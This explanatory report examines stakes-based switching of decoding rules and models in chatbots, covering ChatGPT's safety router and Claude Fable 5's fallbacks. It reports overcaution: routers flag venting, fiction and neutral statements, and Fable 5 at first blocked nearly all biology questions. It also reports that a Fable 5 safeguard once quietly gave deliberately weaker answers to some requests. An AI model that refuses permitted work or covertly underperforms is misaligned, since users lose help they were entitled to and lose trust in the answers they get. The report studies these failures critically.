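*False Floors* tests a choice between models, so it bears on decoding only by analogy. Two decoding rules applied to one model share the same knowledge, so choosing between them could bring a smaller gain. But a decoding study could easily make the same testing mistake. Tuning a switch on questions about heart drugs and testing it on more of them would provide little evidence about how well it works on questions about eviction deadlines. The study should also compare the switch with the best single decoding rule, chosen before anyone sees the test results.

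### No direct test

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a system can reduce harm by detecting high stakes and changing its decoding rule in response. The closest studies change the decoding rule in response to something other than stakes.

In *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates*, Kong and Lin (2026) set the temperature according to the social situation a prompt suggests. Their software uses the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to place each prompt among nine kinds of situation, with assigned temperatures ranging from 0.3 for "rigorous" to 1.5 for "playful". It then blends the assigned temperatures into one for the answer. On varied instructions, this method had a win rate of 30.0%, compared with 25.7% for the best fixed temperature and 22.9% for greedy decoding.

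The software failed on school-level maths. It placed only 5% of the problems nearest to "rigorous" and about a quarter each nearest to "adversarial", "institutional" and "brainstorming". Accuracy was 65.3% at the temperatures it chose, which ranged from 0.82 to 0.88, compared with 77.2% for greedy decoding. Picking a temperature at random did about as well, at 65.8%. A stakes detector that misread drug questions as casual conversation could lower accuracy on them in a similar way, and an average over all kinds of request might not show the drop.

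The other closely related study, *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, tests a method that switches according to whether the model's greedy answer is a refusal. At a temperature of 2, ordinary sampling kept 91.9% of seven models' greedy refusals, and the gate raised this to 98.3%. The gate added only 2% to 4% to the typical response time for other prompts, because the first few words usually show whether a model is about to refuse.

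Separate classifiers that looked for harmful prompts preserved about as many refusals as the gate, but they switched to greedy decoding far too often. On one set of prompts, they switched for up to 77% of the prompts the model would have answered. The gate avoids this because it checks how the model itself would respond. The response gives no comparable sign of high stakes, since a model can answer a question about a dangerous drug combination in the same confident tone as one about a recipe. The gate also adds no protection when the greedy answer is already harmful.

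## What can go wrong when a system switches on detected stakes?

A system that switches on detected stakes can miss people in danger, treat ordinary conversations as emergencies, and handle nearly identical messages differently. All three problems have appeared in chatbots, though the evidence is stronger for some. No company appears to have announced a product that changes its decoding rule in response to stakes. The closest deployed systems switch to a different model instead.

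### ChatGPT's safety routing

OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2, 2025) that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing "signs of acute distress", to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI said that reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently in its tests.

Later that month, people using GPT-4o, an older model that many of them liked for its warmth, noticed that some answers came from a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed the test in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. The system could switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", a much broader trigger than acute distress. It decided message by message, switched only temporarily, and would name the active model if asked. According to *OpenAI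 rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*, Turley also said OpenAI wanted to learn from real use before a wider rollout.

Many paying users were furious. Nield, in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, reports that they could not turn the routing off and often could not tell when it happened. In November, an OpenAI Q&A on Reddit drew more than 1,200 comments, many complaining about the router. By then some answers carried a label naming the substitute model, but users still could not refuse it. The Decoder, a technology news site, cautions that this forum attracts unusually engaged users, so the reaction doesn't show what most people thought.

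OpenAI soon changed where it sent these conversations. In its *Model Release Notes* for October 3, 2025, the company said that an updated GPT-5 Instant, its fast model, now matched the slower GPT-5 Thinking in handling distress. If the user had selected automatic mode or a non-reasoning model, sensitive conversations would go to Instant so that help came sooner.

### A different router and its rollback

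ChatGPT also had a general router, introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. It chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, mainly to give harder questions more thinking time. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) describes complaints about lost control and worse answers. OpenAI responded by bringing back GPT-4o for paying users and said it had fixed faults in the routing.

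On December 11, 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning models for users on its free plan and cheap Go plan. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* give maximizing choice as the reason. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, adds that reasoning could take minutes, that the router had reduced the number of daily users, and that reasoning models cost more to run. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router.

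The Decoder reports that the rollback also ended safety routing for free users, and that OpenAI justified this by citing better safety scores for the new default model, GPT-5.2 Instant. The loss may have been small, because most of these conversations had already been going to an Instant model since October.

In February 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the model at the center of the complaints, from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a guide updated in late 2026, describes a slider for thinking time but does not mention routing by sensitive topic, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT still does this.

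Both routers switched models rather than decoding rules. The ChatGPT case is therefore useful evidence about detection and user reactions, but not about whether voting on high-stakes questions would help.

### Claude's fallbacks

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, switches models to prevent misuse. When a classifier flags a request about subjects such as offensive hacking or dangerous biology, a less capable Claude model answers instead. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, users see a notice, and each answer carries the name of the model that wrote it. If users turn switching off, a flagged request pauses the conversation.

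Fable originally had a safeguard that would quietly weaken its answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, disclosed in one paragraph of the model's 319-page safety document (Fortune, 2026). Critics objected that a user could get a deliberately worse answer without knowing it. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that Anthropic apologized and made the switch visible, but it describes the target as suspected attempts to train other models on Claude's answers.

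### Which failures have happened?

A stakes-based switch can fail in at least eight ways. In this table, "observed" means the failure has appeared in a deployed chatbot or in tests of one, even if nobody has measured how often it happens.

| Failure | Status |
|---|---|
| The system misses a serious question in casual words | Observed in related systems |
| It flags harmless fiction or venting | Observed |
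| A small change of wording crosses the threshold | Observed in one small test |
| The careful mode repeats a systematic error | Inferred from experiments on voting |
| Extra samples delay urgent help | Inferred |
| Evaluators test one mode and assume the result covers both | Mixed results observed in capability tests; inferred for safety tests |
| Users change their wording to get or avoid a mode | Partly observed |
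| Detection works less well for some languages or groups | Inferred; users have complained, but without measurements |

### Missed danger and false alarms

A detector learns from examples, so it can miss danger expressed in words the examples lacked. For example, it might give "ok to have a few beers w my heart pills lol" a lower score than a formal question about the same interaction. The sign of danger may also be in an earlier message, as with the patient who was due for sedation.

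Chatbots do miss such cases. Fried and Mills (2026), in *AI safety gaps*, report that the nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Most models were too willing to help with tasks such as farewell notes even when the user's distress was apparent. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes tests of the alerts that ChatGPT is supposed to send parents. Testers posing as teenagers talked about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder for up to an hour without setting one off. Neither study tested the safety router. Sending a parental alert may also require stronger evidence than switching models does, since a false alert could do more damage.

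One remedy is to give the software more context. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes, called safety summaries, that carry relevant facts from one conversation to the next for a limited time. With these notes and new training, safe responses in difficult tests that spanned several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so a 39% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 28% or from 70% to 97%. The notes also reduce privacy, because the system keeps a record of what people said in some of their worst moments.

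The opposite failure is a false alarm, which can happen because fiction, jokes and complaints about work share many words with real emergencies. In the Reddit session, users said the router had reacted to venting about work and to fictional violence in Dungeons & Dragons games. Text the user never typed can also trigger a switch. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, its classifiers also read files, web search results and anything else the model reads.

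Real emergencies are also much rarer than the high-stakes messages in the earlier examples. OpenAI estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, if a detector caught 80% of these messages and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, only about 4% of its flags would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.04%. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases.

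An operator can make the detector more precise or choose a response that does little harm when the detector is wrong. Anthropic did the first with Fable 5, which it had launched with almost all biology questions blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it cut biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests but gives no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell how much protection the change removed, if any. As an example of the second approach, a novelist loses less if a different model writes the scene than if the system replies with a crisis hotline number.

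### Two answers to nearly the same question

Any threshold separates some messages that are almost identical. If a system switches decoding rules at a score of 0.50, two patients with the same problem might send questions that score 0.49 and 0.51, and the system would answer them under different rules.

The only direct example comes from Lex (2025), a user who analyzed 48 exchanges with ChatGPT in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*. Lex found that GPT-5 itself answered "Distil that last reply for me," but that "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me." went to a safety model. Nexus was the user's name for the chatbot. This is weak evidence because it is one pair of messages, and each followed a different reply. Still, the second message contains no sign of distress, so the case also looks like a false alarm.

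Switching message by message can cause inconsistency within a conversation. Someone asking about ibuprofen might mention warfarin in one message and then write "so is one tablet ok?" in the next. If the system flags only the first message, it could warn against ibuprofen under one rule and then allow it under the other. Goldman quotes Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, who suspected but could not confirm that the general GPT-5 router caused subtle contradictions by sending parts of one query to different models.

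The system could instead stay in careful mode after switching. Claude does this, remaining on the substitute model for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes back. But this makes each false alarm last longer. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of messages independently, a harmless conversation of 30 messages has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. False alarms would affect an average of 4.2 messages per conversation if the system stayed switched, compared with 0.3 if it switched only for flagged messages. A compromise is to require a high score to enter careful mode and several low scores in a row to leave it.

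### More confidence and less speed

A careful mode built on voting can make a wrong answer look more trustworthy. In the earlier example, 60% of a model's samples wrongly described a dangerous drug combination as safe, and a vote of fifteen samples raised the chance of that answer to 79%. If the interface also displays a message that the answer was produced with extra care, the user has more reason to believe it without calling a pharmacist.

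This failure is an inference, because nobody appears to have tested whether people trust answers from such a mode more. The error itself is well documented, for instance in the radiology study by Wind and colleagues. An operator should therefore describe what the system did, such as "12 of 15 answers agreed", without calling the answer verified. Retrieved documents can also correct some systematic errors.

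Experts don't always agree on what a careful answer is. OpenAI found that clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. A careful mode could therefore follow its instructions and still give advice that many clinicians would reject.

Drawing many samples can also delay urgent help, such as when a parent asks what to do after a child swallows medicine. A chatbot normally shows its answer as it generates it, so the parent can start reading almost at once, but a system that takes a vote among samples can't show an answer until enough of them are complete.

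Suppose an answer takes 10 seconds in 90% of cases and 30 seconds in the other 10%. One answer takes 12 seconds on average, but fifteen generated at the same time take about 26, because there is a 79% chance that at least one is slow. The system can save most of this time by stopping once eight answers agree, but the parent still sees nothing for the first 10 seconds.

No published measurement shows that extra sampling has delayed help in a real emergency, but OpenAI gave speed as its reason for moving sensitive conversations from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5 Instant. The best way to avoid delay is probably to show urgent instructions, such as an emergency number, before any voting starts. With GPT-6, ChatGPT can already begin an answer while the model is still working, but early text is hard to take back if later samples contradict it.

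### Tests that cover only one mode

A system with two modes has at least three harm rates that matter, one for each mode and one for the whole system. If the detector catches a share r of high-stakes questions, the harm rate on those questions is

h = r × h_careful + (1 − r) × h_ordinary

Suppose the harm rate is 2% in careful mode and 6% in ordinary mode, and the detector catches 55% of high-stakes questions, like the best one McKenzie and colleagues tested. The whole system's harm rate on those questions is then 0.55 × 2% + 0.45 × 6% = 3.8%. Testing only the careful mode would give 2%, about half the true rate. The true rate could be higher if the model handles casually worded questions worse, because the detector tends to miss those.

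Independent testers have already had trouble of this kind when measuring capability. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that when they tested Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 answered some of the questions. The testing company Artificial Analysis recorded a switch on about 8% of tasks and published blended scores. Vals AI published two sets of scores. Fable 5 got 93.18% on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond when Opus could answer the flagged questions, and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure.

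The result also depended on how evaluators reached the model. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, switched automatically but recorded the switch in a separate log. Through Anthropic's programming interface, a flagged request got a refusal unless the developer had turned on the fallback.

There is no documented case of anyone being hurt because a safety test covered the wrong mode, but published results can be hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) presents the October changes as an improvement to ChatGPT's default model and reports a 65% to 80% reduction in responses that fell short of OpenAI's standards. Some of the supporting tests compare two models, and some estimates come from real use, where new safeguards arrived alongside the new model. Neither measures how often the router missed a sensitive conversation.

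The remedy is to test each mode separately, test the whole system on realistic messages, and record which mode produced each answer. The tests also need random sampling, because a test that uses only greedy answers can miss rare harmful ones.

### Wording to suit the detector

People learn which words change a chatbot's behavior. Someone who gets a long, cautious answer after mentioning chest pain may leave it out next time, and the model then lacks the most important fact. Others may exaggerate to get a more careful answer, which sends ordinary questions to the system's slower mode.

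Some evidence suggests that wording affects which mode people get. According to DigitPatrox's *OpenAI is routing GPT-4o to safety models when it detects harmful activities*, asking ChatGPT to think harder could send a message to GPT-5's reasoning model. When Anthropic's classifiers flag a request, the company tells the user that editing the message often helps. That is reasonable advice for someone with a harmless question, but it also teaches people to word their messages to suit the detector. No study has measured how often users withhold important facts for that purpose. Some people will also try to manipulate a detector, and WinBuzzer notes that visible safeguards may be easier to probe.

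The best way to keep honest users from rewording their questions is to offer a careful mode that they don't want to avoid. An operator can also provide a button for requesting that mode, so that nobody has to make a question sound more alarming than it is to trigger it.

### Languages and groups

A detector trained mostly on English conversations may miss danger in other languages, in dialects or in the indirect ways some people talk about illness. These misses may not be obvious from the overall detection rate. If 90% of high-stakes messages are in English and the detector catches 80% of those but only 40% of the rest, it still catches 76% overall. False alarms can also be uneven, because some groups express ordinary feelings in words that are associated with a crisis in the training examples.

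The evidence so far consists of user complaints. In the Reddit session, neurodivergent users said that ChatGPT had become overly cautious about neutral statements, and one accused OpenAI of discriminating against people who were safe and wanted to vent. These accounts don't show that the router flagged neurodivergent users more often than others, and no one has published a comparison of its errors across languages or groups.

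Operators could publish miss rates and false alarm rates for each major language and group, and give people a way to correct mistakes. OpenAI has a related system that estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18, and adults it wrongly places in the teenage version can prove their age with a selfie. This helps, but it leaves the person affected to fix the error.

### One conservative rule for a whole product

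The simplest alternative is to use the same conservative decoding rule for every question. The system then needs no detector, which could miss a high-stakes question that is casually worded, and rewording a question can't change which rule applies. Evaluators also have only one mode to test. This suits a narrow product such as a hospital's dosing assistant, where most questions are high-stakes.

For a general chatbot, greedy decoding takes no extra samples, but voting takes many. If the earlier detector flags 650 of 10,000 messages, drawing fifteen samples for each flagged message and one for each of the others takes 19,100 answers. Voting on every message takes 150,000, nearly eight times as many. Either rule can entrench systematic errors, and using a single rule for everyone spreads those errors to every user who asks the same question.

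An operator who can train the model can instead build caution into it. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes training GPT-5 to be as helpful as possible within safety limits when a user's intent is unclear. One example is a question about the energy needed to ignite fireworks, which could come from a student or from someone building a bomb. OpenAI also improved how its default model handles distress. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, its automated tests rated the October version of GPT-5 as meeting the company's standards 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. This approach doesn't need a separate detector, but the model still has to recognize the danger, and retraining can also change its behavior on ordinary questions.

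### A setting the user can see

A visible setting lets people decide when to trade speed for care. They often know things that a detector doesn't, such as whether they are asking about a drug out of curiosity or are about to take it. A setting also addresses the main complaint about ChatGPT's routing, which was that it overrode the user's choice.

ChatGPT already has settings for how long the model reasons, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* recommends the longer ones "when the stakes are higher" or the question is harder. An operator could offer voting in the same way.

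But few people use such settings. The Decoder reports figures from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, showing that less than 1% of free users used reasoning models before the general router arrived and 7% did shortly afterwards. Among Plus subscribers, the share rose from 7% to 24%. A person in an emergency is especially unlikely to look for a setting, and someone who doesn't realize that a question is dangerous has no reason to.

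Access can also depend on what people pay. In late 2026 ChatGPT's free users could turn on extra thinking for harder questions, but only paying customers could choose the higher levels. A setting can change without the user knowing. In January 2026 OpenAI accidentally reduced the thinking time of GPT-5.2's Extended setting and did not restore it until February 4. For more than three weeks, anyone who chose that setting for an important question got less thinking than before.

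### Telling the user that samples disagree

A system can also generate several answers to the same question and tell the user when they conflict. For example, it might write, "I answered this question five times. I concluded that this combination is safe three times and that it isn't twice. Please check with a pharmacist." The system doesn't need to detect the stakes to do this, and the user sees the disagreement that a majority vote would hide.

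If a question has only two possible answers and the model gets it wrong 60% of the time, five samples would conflict in 91% of cases. If the model is wrong 2% of the time, they would conflict in about 10% of cases, and the user would usually have received the right answer anyway. But if the model is wrong 99% of the time, they would conflict in only about 5% of cases. The notice is therefore good at exposing unstable answers but nearly useless against the most consistent errors, where the user may take its absence as reassurance.

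The operator has to pay for extra samples on every question, including ordinary ones. People may also learn to ignore frequent notices, as they do with alarms that are usually false. The software needs to distinguish real contradictions from harmless differences. Two soup recipes that use different amounts of onion don't call for a warning, but two answers about warfarin may contradict each other because one contains the word "not".
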